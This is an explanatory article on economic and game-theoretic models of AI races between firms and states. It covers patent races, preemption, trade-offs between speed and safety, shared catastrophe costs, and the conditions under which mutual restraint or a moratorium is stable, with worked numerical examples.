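# Economic models of geopolitical competition over AI

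## What the models describe and the economics they borrow

Economic models of competition over AI are simplified mathematical accounts of how rivals, which may be companies or countries, behave when each would gain from reaching some level of AI before the others. This situation is called a race, and the prize is the leader's advantage in profit, security or power. AI differs from most technologies that economists have studied in this way because some of its developers believe it carries an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Some models include that risk as a probability, a rate or a cost, and others leave it out. Related work mostly leaves out the rivals and deals with which tasks AI can take over or how much danger a given amount of economic growth is worth.

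Two countries might speed up AI development even if both believe that hurrying could end in disaster for everyone. Distrust is roughly the reason, but it covers several different situations. A country might want to race whatever its rival does, in which case reassurance would achieve nothing. It might instead want to race only because it expects its rival to, in which case reassurance could end the race. It might also count its own share of the danger and ignore the share that falls on others. We can't tell from a model alone which case the world is in, but writing down the payoffs shows what each case requires, and some of the results are counterintuitive.

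### The basic concepts

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Everyone driving on the left is an equilibrium, since a driver who switched sides alone would risk a crash. Everyone driving on the right is another, so a game can have more than one equilibrium. Reinganum (1982), in *A Dynamic Game of R and D*, states the underlying assumption that each firm maximises its own payoff and takes its rivals' strategies as given.

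An equilibrium need not be good for anyone. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a game with a bad one. In the table below, countries A and B each choose between restraint and racing. Each cell gives A's payoff first and B's second, and all the numbers are invented.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

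If B restrains, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing. So A races either way, and B does too, by the same reasoning. Each ends up with 1, when both could have had 3 by restraining. Trust would not change this, because a country certain of its rival's restraint still does better by racing.

Adding the risk of a catastrophe that would hit both countries lowers each one's payoff by 2, the expected loss, in every cell where at least one of them races.

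| Coordination game | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −2 | −1, −1 |

A now prefers restraint if B restrains (3 against 2), but still prefers to race if B races (−1 against −2). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria, so this is a coordination game, in which trust matters a great deal.

In this table, even a very large catastrophe does not remove the racing equilibrium. If the cost rises from 2 to 100, a country facing a racing rival gets −99 by racing and −100 by holding back, so it still races, because it bears the cost either way. A larger catastrophe does reduce how much trust restraint requires. With a cost of *C*, restraint is the better choice whenever the chance that the rival restrains is above 1/*C*, which is 50 percent for a cost of 2 and 1 percent for a cost of 100. These results assume that two racers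 are no more dangerous than one. If a second racer doubled the cost from 2 to 4, each country would get −3 from mutual racing. A country facing a racing rival would then do better to hold back and get −2, so the racing equilibrium would disappear.

Some developers describe their own position as a coordination game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins its model of two AI firms from this exchange. The exchange is weak evidence about the firms' payoffs, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain from a pause that bound everybody, and could say so without committing to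 anything.

An externality is a harm or benefit to others that a party does not count when deciding what to do. The textbook example is a factory that pollutes a river and ruins the fishery downstream. A step in AI development might bring one country a gain of 60 and add an expected loss of 50 to each of two countries, including itself. That country counts a net gain of 10 and goes ahead, although the two countries together are 40 worse off. This is a shared hazard, a risk that one developer creates and everybody bears. The country is not reckless in the ordinary sense, because it counts its own expected loss in full and ignores only the other country's.

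Economists measure how bad such behaviour is by comparing it with the choice of a planner, an imagined single decision-maker who maximises everyone's welfare. The planner here counts both losses and refuses the step. Some models use a narrower benchmark, such as the plan two cooperating firms would choose to maximise their joint profit, which leaves out customers and bystanders. A race can look tolerable by that benchmark even when it is bad by the planner's.

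The models account for time through two rates, a hazard rate and a discount rate. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that catastrophe strikes, given that it has not struck yet. At 1 percent a month, the chance of getting through a year without catastrophe is 0.99 to the twelfth power, or about 0.89, so the chance of catastrophe within the year is about 11 percent. Over ten years it is about 70 percent. The discount rate measures how much less a player values a payoff because it comes later. At 5 percent a year, 100 in ten years' time is worth about 61 today. A hazard also reduces the value of future payoffs, because a player has to survive to collect them. With the 1 percent monthly hazard included, the 61 falls to about 18. In the formulas, the two rates are added together. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, notes the same addition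 in models of invention, where the hazard is the chance that a laboratory makes its discovery.

### Patent races

Most of the economics these models use predates concern about AI. Around 1980, several economists studied whether competition between firms produces too little or too much research by modeling the firms as racing for a patent.

Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979) gives a very simple version. Each of several identical firms makes one investment at the start, and its completion date is random. A larger investment gives the firm a higher hazard rate of discovery. The firm that finishes first takes the whole prize, so a firm's chance of winning is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. If one firm has a rate of 10 percent a year and another has 20 percent, the second wins two times out of three. The discovery takes 3.3 years on average, compared with five if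 the second firm worked alone. A formula that converts rivals' efforts into chances of winning is called a contest success function.

As more firms join Loury's race, each spends less, but the first success comes sooner. Each firm still spends more than is best for society because it ignores how its spending reduces the others' chances. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, likewise found that competition in research can push innovation past the social optimum. In their model, firms may do research too fast while taking too few risks. Risk here means the risk that firms take on in their own research, not danger to outsiders.

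Reinganum let firms adjust their spending over time and gave a smaller reward to a latecomer who imitates the winner. Effort rises with the winner's reward and falls with the imitator's, so it depends on the gap between coming first and coming second. With perfect patents, an extra rival makes each firm spend more in Reinganum's model but less in Loury's. The main difference is that Loury's firms pay everything at the start while Reinganum's pay as they go. Since the effect of an extra rival depends on such details, the number of competitors alone is a weak guide to how much each will spend.

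These models are called races, but no firm in them can ever pull ahead, because past research has no effect on a firm's current chance of discovery. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) makes this point and presents a model in which experience accumulates and each firm can watch the other. If the patent is worth pursuing for one firm but not for two that both stay to the end, the smallest head start decides the outcome. The leader will be first to reach the point where staying in is profitable even against a rival, and the follower, foreseeing this, quits at once. Competition returns when the follower can jump ahead, either because research comes in stages and the follower might get lucky and finish one first, or because the leader sees the follower's progress only after a delay.

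*Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) reached a similar result for two players racing to a finishing line, where the eventual winner often behaves as if it had no rival. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) added chance to the players' progress. In that model, the leader works harder than the follower, and efforts increase as the gap between them closes. This result gives a formal basis to the common belief that close races are fierce, although the model concerns effort towards the finish and includes no choice about safety.

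### Moving first and waiting

In another group of models, the technology is fixed and firms choose when to adopt it. Preemption means acting earlier than one would alone, for fear that a rival will act first. Suppose a firm on its own would buy a new machine in year ten, once the price has fallen. If going first is worth a lot, its rival plans for year nine, so the firm plans for year eight, and so on, back to the date when going first is worth no more than going second. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of preemption equalises the gains of two competing firms in this way. They also found that if the gain from preemption is small enough, both firms can adopt late together.

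Preemption means giving up the value of waiting, which Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made into a general theory of investment in a 1994 book. For example, a project costs 100 and will turn out next year to be worth either 160 or 60, with equal chances. Investing now yields 10 on average. Waiting a year and investing only if the project is worth 160 yields 30 on average, ignoring discounting. The extra 20 is the value of keeping the option open. *Real Options and Game Theory* (Weeds 2002) lists three conditions for this value to exist: the future is uncertain, the investor cannot fully undo the investment, and the investor is able to delay. A rival may remove the ability to delay by taking the project first. In the example, waiting is worse than investing now if the chance of that happening during the year exceeds two thirds.

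In Weeds's patent-race model, two firms watch the value of a patent fluctuate randomly, and each decides when to sink a fixed sum into research. For some parameter values, one firm invests early. For others, both wait longer than a firm with no competitor would, because each knows that its own investment would prompt the other to invest and start the race. Weeds compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until someone breaks away near the end. Whether firms rush therefore depends not only on the winner's advantage, but also on how fast the rival can respond and how much of the leader's advantage survives the response.

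### What a loser could lose

In all of these models, a losing firm loses at most what it invested and, in the adoption models, perhaps some profit on its existing business. In Loury's model it loses its one payment, and in Reinganum's it loses what it has spent on research so far. Reinganum's model includes a date she calls Doomsday, but she lets readers interpret it as the day the firms give up, and no firm's research brings it closer. Tan (2026) makes the same observation in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* about later work on the option to wait, where the loss is at most the sunk cost of the investment.

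A shared catastrophe removes that cap. In the example of the 100-unit project, an investor who waits is safe from the bad outcome, but a country that spends nothing on AI can still lose everything through another country's accident. The results of the 1980s therefore do not carry over to AI automatically, and each model needs its own assumption about what waiting protects against.

### Four questions to put to a model

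Much of the disagreement between otherwise similar AI race models comes from their different assumptions about whether the players are firms or states, what the prize is, who bears the catastrophe, and whether rivals can observe and respond to each other's actions.

The size of the prize matters less than how much of it a latecomer can still get. Reinganum's result suggests a mild race if the second country to build a system soon enjoys most of the benefits, and a hard one if the first can shut the second out for good. The catastrophe may fall on the developer alone, on all the developers or on the whole world, and a risk that a developer bears alone restrains it far more than a shared one does. In the patent race model of Fudenberg and colleagues, observation lets a leader protect its lead and drives the follower out. But where both sides would rather stop, observation could let each check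 that the other has done so.

Most formal race models, including most of those about AI, have firms as their players. Fudenberg and Koh write about two companies and mention states only in a footnote, where they suggest competition between the United States and China as another possible application. Arms-race models do start from states, and their equations make each country's spending respond to the other's. Applying a result about firms to governments needs a separate argument. The firms in these models maximise discounted profit. A government may care more about security than revenue, may look decades ahead or only to the next election, and has several competing companies under it that may not share its aims. A government can also tax firms, license them or make them pay for damage, but no authority can do the same to two rival governments, so a remedy that works for firms in a model may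 have no one to apply it between states.

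## Contests in which speed is bought with safety

In a patent race, a firm chooses how much to spend. In contest models of AI, developers also choose how much care to take, and most of these models assume that care slows a developer down, an assumption known as the speed–safety trade-off. Under this assumption, a developer that takes less care is more likely to win, but the system it wins with is also more likely to cause a disaster.

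### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) presents a very simple model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. The losers' safety levels have no effect, because the race ends with the first AI.

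The maximum *µ* measures how much capability matters. When *µ* is small, the teams are nearly equal in capability, and cutting safety is the main way to get ahead.

A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity, or how much a team minds a rival's victory. A team does not care who wins when *e* = 0, and finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

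Suppose neither of two teams knows its own capability or the other's. Armstrong and his co-authors thought AI research was close to this state when they wrote, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. If both teams choose the same *s*, each wins half the time. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is *seε*/*µ*. The expected loss is *ε*/2, because the team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now less likely to succeed. The gain and loss are equal at *s* = *µ*/(2*e*), which is the equilibrium. If the formula gives more than 1, both teams choose complete safety.

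With *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half in equilibrium, the chance of disaster is 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is 1/4. If both chose complete safety, each would still win half the time, and its expected payoff would be 1/2. But even a team certain that its rival had chosen complete safety would do best by cutting its own level to about 0.82, which would raise its expected payoff from 0.50 to 0.54. In this respect the race resembles the prisoner's dilemma, although a team cuts safety less against a completely safe rival than it does in equilibrium.

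### Why knowing more can be worse

If each team learns its own capability but not its rival's, again with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, then in equilibrium each sets its safety at half its capability. When the rival follows this rule, its score is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1/2. A team with capability *x* and safety *s* therefore beats it with probability 2(*x* − *s*) and has an expected payoff of 2*s*(*x* − *s*), which is highest at *s* = *x*/2. Since both teams follow the same rule, the more capable one always wins. The higher of two random capabilities averages 2/3, so the winner's safety averages 1/3 and the chance of disaster is two in three.

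If both teams know both capabilities, the weaker one can calculate how far it would have to cut safety to win. At full enmity, it prefers any chance of success to losing, so the leader stays ahead only if its own safety level is no higher than the gap between the two capabilities. That gap averages 1/3, so the chance of disaster is again two in three.

The table gives the chance of disaster in several cases, worked out from the paper's formulas.

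| Case | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

The risk is lowest in every case when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. But teams that already know their own capability may become either more or less dangerous when they also learn their rivals'. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so the winner takes risks only if every team is weak. When all capabilities are public, the winner takes risks whenever the second team is close behind. As *µ* grows, the top two teams are still fairly often close, but it becomes rare for every team to be weak, so public information is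 more dangerous in the third row. With less enmity, a weaker team is more willing to let the leader win, and public information can be safer than private information.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) studies the same three conditions with states as the players. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. On balance, public information is less dangerous than private information in the model, except when the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance nearly guarantees a win. The warning that transparency intensifies a race therefore applies mainly to close races over a prize that the loser cannot share.

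More enmity raises the danger under all three conditions, but some danger can remain even without enmity. With two teams, *µ* = 1, and each team knowing only its own capability, the chance of disaster falls towards one in three as enmity approaches zero. A team with very little capability hardly ever wins, so it loses little by cutting safety, and teams with slightly more capability cut theirs in response.

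The 50 and 67 percent figures also depend on an extreme preference, because a team with *e* = 1 regards human extinction as no worse than a rival's successful AI. If a team considered a rival's success only a tenth as bad as a disaster, two teams that knew nothing would choose complete safety unless *µ* was below 0.2.

### How many rivals are most dangerous

When teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, equilibrium safety with *n* teams is *s* = *µ*/(*en*), so more teams mean less safety. A small cut in safety adds as much to a team's chance of winning with five teams as with two. But the team faces the added danger from that cut only when it wins, which happens one time in five instead of one in two. Extra teams also raise the danger when all capabilities are public.

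When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the chance of disaster instead of raising it. With enmity at 0.5 and *µ* = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance from 56 to 72 percent. With *µ* = 5, the same change lowers it from 3 to 1.3 percent, because only weak teams take risks at that value and the strongest of five teams is rarely weak.

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches a different result by changing who can cause the catastrophe. Each player *i* chooses how powerful and unrestricted to make its technology, *x*ᵢ. Any technology that reaches an unknown level of power triggers a catastrophe for everyone, so the danger depends on the least restrained player, whether or not that player would have won. If there is no catastrophe, player *i* wins with probability *x*ᵢ^α / Σⱼ *x*ⱼ^α, where α measures how decisive an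 advantage is. A catastrophe gives every player −1, losing gives 0, and winning gives a prize π that may differ between players.

A player gains nothing by being more restrained than a rival, since the rival already determines the danger. All the players therefore end up at the same level, and how safe that level can be depends on the player that most wants to win. Complete recklessness is always an equilibrium, for the same reason that mutual racing was one in the coordination game. Safer equilibria may exist, but they disappear if α is high enough, even when every player values winning far less than it fears catastrophe.

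In Polborn's model, the danger is often greatest with two players. With α = 1, a player that makes its technology 1 percent more powerful than the others' raises its chance of winning by about 0.25 percentage points against one rival, but by only 0.09 points against nine. The expected harm to that player from the extra danger hardly shrinks as rivals are added, because a catastrophe would hit it no matter who was about to win. By Polborn's equilibrium condition, the temptation to relax restrictions is greatest with two players whenever the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe, which is the natural assumption when the risk is extinction.

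A careless team in Armstrong's race does harm only if it wins, whereas in Polborn's it can destroy everyone without winning. Polborn's assumption seems closer to an industry in which several developers run powerful systems at once. Even so, his result gives little reason to welcome new entrants, because an extra player reduces recklessness only if it is no keener to win than the keenest existing player.

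Counting the rivals can be difficult. *The race for an artificial general intelligence* (Naudé and Dimitri, 2019) models a winner-takes-all contest in which every participant pays for its research whether or not it wins. In the model, only the most competitive teams take part, so the number of active racers may be much smaller than the number of organisations that could join.

### One pool of resources, divided among more firms

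*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives each firm limited resources to split between speed and safety, whereas developers in the previous two models have no budget to allocate. The firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above the human level. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first. Spending on safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it brings "doom".

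If the same total resources are divided among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. A firm without rivals that slows down only waits longer for its prize, but a firm with rivals may lose it. If all firms are equal, a rival is as likely as the firm itself to succeed next when there is one rival, and nine times as likely when there are nine, so delay puts the prize at much greater risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) treats this kind of underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism and sets out to measure its size.

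Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors also find a critical market size. Achieving AGI has a positive expected value for the firms below that size and a negative one above it, yet they race even when it is negative. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be rational. Suppose AGI has a 20 percent chance of causing doom, which every firm values at −100, and the winner gets 10 if there is no doom. The expected payoff is 8 − 20 = −12 for winning and −20 for losing to an equally dangerous rival. A firm would prefer that nobody built AGI, which would give it 0, but if somebody is going to build it, the firm would rather win. Dziuda gives this explanation in an account by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris 2026). The same reasoning sustained mutual racing in the coordination game.

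Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because firms put some of the extra resources into safety. Above a critical number of firms, extra resources raise the risk of doom.

A simplified calculation shows why extra resources might raise the share a firm spends on safety when AGI's expected value to it is positive, and lower that share when the value is negative. A firm deciding how much to hurry compares an immediate win with the value of staying in the race. Suppose AGI is worth 2 to the firm on average, counting wins, losses and doom. If someone reaches AGI at a rate of 20 percent a year and the discount rate is 5 percent, staying in the race is worth 2 × 20/25 = 1.6. If extra resources raise the rate to 45 percent, staying in is worth 2 × 45/50 = 1.8. An immediate win is worth no more than before, so the firm has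 less reason to hurry and spends a larger share on safety. If AGI is instead worth −2 on average, the same resources lower the value of staying in from −1.6 to −1.8, so the firm has more reason to hurry and spends a larger share on speed.

This complicates the case for restricting computing power, because a restriction that makes a crowded race safer could make a race between two or three firms more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A firm that can credibly commit to a slower and safer approach also induces its rivals to slow down, and a cautious public project can have a similar effect. Rival countries cannot be merged, so the parts of the analysis that apply best to states are those on commitments and on why a country might race towards something it expects to regret.

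### When a leader or a laggard cuts safety

States have previously accepted shared risks to gain an advantage. In 1942, physicists working on the American atomic bomb worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to one account Polborn cites, Arthur Compton, a leader of the project, would have stopped the work if the chance had exceeded about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly below that. Polborn considers such precision a fantasy because the real uncertainty was whether the physicists were using the right model.

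*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary draft, starts from the same episode and models a race between two states. Each state's technical knowledge grows by chance over time, so the state that is behind may catch up. In every period, a state can wait until it understands the technology better or deploy at once. If it deploys, it chooses between the most powerful version it can build and a weaker version that it understands better. The powerful version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states.

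Whether a laggard cuts safety depends on how hostile it is to the leader and how far behind it is. A laggard that has little chance of winning, or that can live with the leader's victory, holds back from deploying risky technology. It may start to deploy it if it catches up, so a closer race is more dangerous in this case. A hostile laggard that is only somewhat behind cuts safety because it can't win otherwise. If it catches up, the danger falls, because it can now win without taking that risk. The leader may also take more risk in response, sometimes deploying early to stop the laggard from deploying something reckless.

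Slowing down a rival's technology might therefore keep a moderately hostile rival out of the race, but it might also push a very hostile and capable one to trade safety for speed, which the slowdown was meant to prevent. As a rough comparison, the draft suggests that Britain would be unlikely to make that trade to beat the United States to a new weapon, while Russia might.

### Subsidies and shared profits

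The same problem arises when a government tries to help the more careful developer. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model agents that divide their spending between safety and performance, and compute the equilibrium numerically for different prices of computing power. Subsidising an agent often improves safety if it is much more safety-conscious or much more productive than its rivals, but can often do harm if it is only somewhat better. This is plausibly because a modest advantage does not decide the race, so rivals respond to the stronger competitor by moving money from safety to performance. A government would therefore need to know how much more cautious a developer is than its rivals, which developers have an incentive to exaggerate.

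Raising the loser's payoff is another possible way to make a race safer. Under a windfall clause, firms promise in advance to share very large profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a promise to an earlier race model. In this model, firms can still gain from signing when competition is well under way, and they often have more reason to sign when everyone's capabilities are public. In Armstrong's terms, profit-sharing works like a reduction in enmity, because it makes losing less bad. It would help less between two states that fear each other's military power, since military power is much harder to share than money.

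### Does safety really cost speed?

All of these results depend to some degree on the trade-off between speed and safety. Evolutionary models of AI races, in which players copy successful strategies, usually assume it too. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected to Armstrong's model on the grounds that developers need some safety for their systems to work in the real world. For example, a customer has little use for an AI agent that ignores instructions.

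In Armstrong's two-team race with *µ* = 1, *e* = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If every improvement in safety also raised a team's score, both would choose complete safety and the danger would vanish. Suppose instead that safety raises the score up to some level and lowers it beyond that. If that level is 0.6, both teams choose 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. If it is 0.3, they still choose 0.5, because customers reward only safety that the teams would have provided anyway. The danger therefore depends on whether preventing a catastrophe takes more precautions than making a product work. Stafford and his co-authors concede that the design that gives a state the greatest advantage may sometimes also reduce shared risks, but they expect a trade-off to remain in other respects.

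Safety findings may also spread to rivals. Suppose that in the same race each team benefits from its rival's safety work as much as from its own, while only its own work slows it down. At full enmity, neither team cares whether the other's AI would be safe, so each uses its rival's findings to halve its own safety work, and the chance of disaster stays at 50 percent. With enmity at 0.75, this spillover lowers the chance of disaster from 33 to 17 percent, because each team has some reason to make a rival's victory safer. Publishing safety research therefore helps most between developers that could tolerate each other's success.

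*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) considers a bargain in which a lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The bargain can sometimes be self-enforcing, because a side that breaks it loses the benefits. When the rewards of being ahead are high, though, it can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

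Safety improvements can increase total risk. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, making a powerful version of the technology somewhat safer may lead a state to deploy it when the state would otherwise have waited or used a weaker version. Further improvements reliably reduce total risk only past a certain level of safety. That level is lower when enmity is high, because very hostile states would have deployed the powerful version anyway.

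A race can also be dangerous even when safety work does not slow development. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), safety advances by itself at a fixed rate, and two firms choose only how fast to develop their AI. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety. If the hazard rate rises in proportion to that gap, racing by both firms remains an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the firms can. A firm that waits for safety to catch up risks losing ground to a rival that does not wait.

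## Country payoffs: when racing pays and when mutual restraint does

Much of the argument over an AI race between the United States and China is about how bad it would be for each government to come second, compared with a catastrophe that would hit both countries.

### Security as a lead over a rival

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give each state *i* a security payoff that also depends on its rival *j*:

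*U*ᵢ = *m*ᵢ − *ψm*ⱼ

Here *m* is a state's AI capability, and the rivalry coefficient *ψ* > 0 measures how much the state minds its rival's capability.

Suppose that a year of racing adds 10 to a state's capability, a pause adds nothing, and the rivalry coefficient *ψ* is 0.5. If both states race, each gains 10 − 5 = 5. If one pauses alone, it loses 5 while its rival gains 10. If both pause, nothing changes. Pausing therefore leaves a state 10 worse off whatever its rival does, which makes racing the dominant choice. The value of *ψ* does not affect this difference, because pausing does not reduce the rival's capability.

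Catalini and his co-authors add a trade-off between speed and safety to their model. Alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend, slows the growth of capability, so each state cuts alignment to the lowest level it can tolerate.

They call the result a prisoner's dilemma, but in their formula mutual racing leaves both states worse off only if *ψ* is above 1. When both race, each gains 5 if *ψ* is 0.5 and loses 5 if *ψ* is 1.5. In their account, the race is harmful because of the danger from misaligned AI, but the states' payoff has no term for that danger. They justify this by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate risk and misalignment a prospective one. So racing is dominant partly because the formula leaves out catastrophe. If each state instead expected to lose *c* whenever at least one of them raced, a state with a paused rival would gain 10 − *c* from racing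 and would do better to pause if *c* were above 10.

### Adding a cost of catastrophe

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model a race in which acceleration harms both countries. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first gets *A*, and the other adopts it later and gets *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from misuse, uncontrolled AI and conflict between great powers.

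The table below uses invented numbers. Coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and a country that races alone has an 80 percent chance of coming first. Only the loss from a catastrophe differs between the columns. Each cell gives country 1's payoff first.

| Choices | Catastrophe cost of 10 | Catastrophe cost of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 60, 60 | 60, 60 |
| Only country 1 races | 74, 26 | 44, −4 |
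| Only country 2 races | 26, 74 | −4, 44 |
| Both race | 50, 50 | 20, 20 |

With a cost of 10, a country does better by racing whether its rival restrains (74 against 60) or races (50 against 26). This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a cost of 40, it does better by restraining if its rival restrains (60 against 44) and by racing if its rival races (20 against −4). The game is then a coordination game, and mutual restraint is stable.

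The switch happens when the cost of racing, *c*, reaches 24. Racing adds 30 percentage points to a country's chance of coming first, and coming first is worth 80 more than coming second, so the expected gain from racing is 24. In general, mutual restraint is stable if *c* is greater than (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). A cost of more than half the first-mover advantage, *A* − *B*, is always enough, because racing can at most raise a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 100%.

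As in the earlier coordination game, a higher cost does not deter a country whose rival is already racing, and Tan argues the same about the size of a shared catastrophe. A higher cost only reduces how confident a country must be that its rival will hold back before it should do the same. Here a country should hold back if the chance that its rival will do so is above 24/*c*, which is 60 percent for a cost of 40.

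Abraham and her co-authors also model a race in rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn returns from less advanced AI. Suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and a country racing alone earns 3 more per round than it would under mutual restraint. If each country must keep to one pace throughout, a country racing alone can expect to collect the extra 3 nine times before AGI arrives. These gains raise the cost needed for stable restraint from 24 to 51.

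That cost falls to about 5 if a country can respond to a rival's acceleration by racing for the rest of the game, assuming that mutual racing earns the same interim returns as mutual restraint. A country that breaks the arrangement then has its advantage for only one round. The threat of retaliation works only if the other country notices the breach, which is one reason Abraham and colleagues strongly emphasize sharing information and verifying commitments.

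In the one-shot model, someone always develops AGI, so restraint means developing it more slowly and carefully, and the delay does not itself lower either country's payoff. If both countries valued getting AGI's benefits sooner, the loss from a catastrophe would have to be larger for restraint to be stable.

### When a moratorium serves both states

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) examines when a state would gain from a moratorium on artificial superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant areas). The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

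In the model, each of two states either races or pauses. A pausing state takes every precaution and causes no catastrophe if it wins. A racing state that wins causes one 15 percent of the time. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states *C*. If both states choose the same policy, the more capable one wins with probability

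*P* = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/*σ*))

where Δ is its lead in capability and *σ* measures uncertainty. This is a logistic formula, whose graph is an S-shaped curve. A lead of zero gives an even chance, a lead equal to *σ* gives 73 percent, and a lead of twice *σ* gives 88 percent. Racing against a pausing rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by e^*B*, where the boost *B* is 0.15/*σ*. With *σ* = 0.1, the odds rise about 4.5 times, so an even chance becomes 82 percent.

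If two equally capable states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1 both pause, each gets 0.5 on average. A state that races alone gets 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This is less than 0.5 when *C* is above 1.59, so neither state then gains by breaking a mutual pause.

If the rival is racing, a state that also races gets 0.425 − 0.15*C*, while one that pauses gets about 0.182 − 0.123*C*. The pausing state wins less often, but a catastrophe is less likely because the winner is sometimes the careful state. With unrounded figures, pausing is better when *C* exceeds 8.86. So mutual racing is the only equilibrium when *C* is below 1.59, both mutual racing and mutual pause are stable between 1.59 and 8.86, and only mutual pause is stable above that. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* has the same sequence of equilibria for two firms as the hazard rate rises.

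In the RAND model, by contrast, racing remains an equilibrium however large the catastrophe, because a single racer is enough to cause the full damage. In the model by Roussel and his co-authors, only the winner's carelessness adds to the risk, so a state can lower the risk by pausing alone. As in Armstrong's and Polborn's models of developers, the result depends on whether a careless loser can still cause a disaster.

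The thresholds fall when the winner's advantage is smaller or the uncertainty is greater. These are the values for equally capable states, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | *C* at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | *C* at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| *W* = 0.7, *σ* = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
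| *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |

When one state is well ahead, the laggard has more to gain from racing than the leader does. With *W* = 1, *σ* = 0.1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses and the laggard races if *C* is between 1.35 and 3.56. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "subversion". If *C* is above 3.56, both pause.

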